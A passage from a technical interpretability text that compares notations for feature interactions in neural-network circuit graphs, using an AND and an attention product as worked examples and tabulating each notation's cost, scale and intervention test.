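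The same mistake is easy to make with features. If an edge is strong on prompts where a feature is active and weak on others, that feature may control the edge, or it may only tend to occur alongside the feature that does. Sorting prompts by the feature's activation can't distinguish these cases, but changing the feature on a fixed prompt can.

The diagrams can also separate direct from indirect control. If education changes the benefit of a treatment only by changing whether people smoke, the path runs from education through smoking to the treatment effect. For a network, such a diagram could show that an early feature changes an attention edge only through a later query feature. However, each effect needs its own diagram, and the arrows depend on the scale used to measure the effect, since any two variables that both affect an outcome interact on some scale.

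### The same two interactions in each notation

Two examples show how the notations differ. The first is an AND of two features, $t = ab$. The second is a product in attention, the output $y = \alpha(q,k)\,v$ of the earlier head that can attend to two positions. The attention weight $\alpha$ is 0.982 when the query and key features are both present and 0.5 otherwise. When features are either on or off, the output equals $y = 0.5v + 0.482\,qkv$.

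| Notation | AND | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted hyperedges | $\{a,b\} \to t$: 1 | $v \to y$: 0.5; $\{q,k,v\} \to y$: 0.482 |
| Synergistic hyperedges | $a \to t$, $b \to t$: 0.311 bits each; $\{a,b\} \to t$: 0.189 | $v \to y$: 1 bit; $q \to y$, $k \to y$: 0.156 each; $\{q,k\} \to y$ and $\{q,k,v\} \to y$: 0.094 each |
| Directed simplices | $(a,t)$, $(b,t)$; also $(a,b,t)$ if $a$ and $b$ are linked | $(q,y)$, $(k,y)$, $(v,y)$; longer lists if the features are linked |
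| PolySAE | $ab$ times a direction in the decoder | None across token positions |
| Product node | $a \to ab \leftarrow b$; $ab \to t$ | $q \to \alpha \leftarrow k$; $\alpha \to \alpha v \leftarrow v$; $\alpha v \to y$ |
| Conditional edge | $a \to t$ with weight $b$ | $v \to y$ with weight $\alpha(q,k)$ |
| Separate graphs | $b = 1$: $a \to t$; $b = 0$: no edge | $q = k = 1$: $v \to y$, 0.982; otherwise $v \to y$, 0.5 |
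| Interaction diagram | $b \to \Delta t_a$ | $q \to \Delta y_v \leftarrow k$ |

Weighted hyperedges, product nodes and conditional edges all give the right output for every combination of features, as long as the product nodes and conditional edges keep their functions. The interaction diagram shows that $q$ and $k$ each change the effect of $v$, but showing that both must be present would take another diagram, for an effect on an effect.

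Synergistic hyperedges do not capture the multiplication by $v$. Adding $v$ to the set $\{q,k\}$ leaves the synergy at 0.094 bits, because information measures how well the outputs can be told apart and ignores their sizes. An output of zero shows that $v$ is absent, and any other output shows the state of the query-key pair.

The notations also differ in their costs and in how a reader could check a claim:

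| Notation | What it can express | Cost | Largest system tested | Check by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperedges with weights or functions | Which parents combine, and how | Up to $2^n - 1$ hyperedges for $n$ parents | 30 simulated variables | Set the parents to every combination and measure the child |
| Synergistic hyperedges | Information available only from several sources together | All joint states of the sources | Eight Boolean nodes, and an air-quality model | Set the sources independently at random |
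| Directed simplicial complex | Groups whose joint suppression changes a target | On the order of $N^{k+1}$ tests | Eight hidden neurons | Compare joint with separate suppression |
| PolySAE | Pairs and triples within one activation vector | About 3% more parameters in GPT-2 small | One layer of Gemma-2-2B | Change the features' causes and measure the product's direction |
| Product node | Any interaction with a known function | One node per product | Digit-pair features in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Hold the node fixed while changing its parents |
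| Conditional edge | How one effect depends on other features | One function per edge | Attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Change the source at several values of the control |
| Separate graphs | The effects in each context | Up to $2^m$ graphs | Pairs of prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Change only the suspected context feature |
| Interaction diagram | What changes a chosen effect | One diagram per effect | Worked examples in epidemiology | Set the modifier and measure the effect again |

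Checking the hyperedge takes four measurements of $t$ for the AND and eight for the attention product, because a third-order coefficient depends on every combination of $q$, $k$ and $v$. In both cases the researcher must set the target's direct inputs and hold everything else that feeds it fixed, so that a chain isn't recorded as an interaction.
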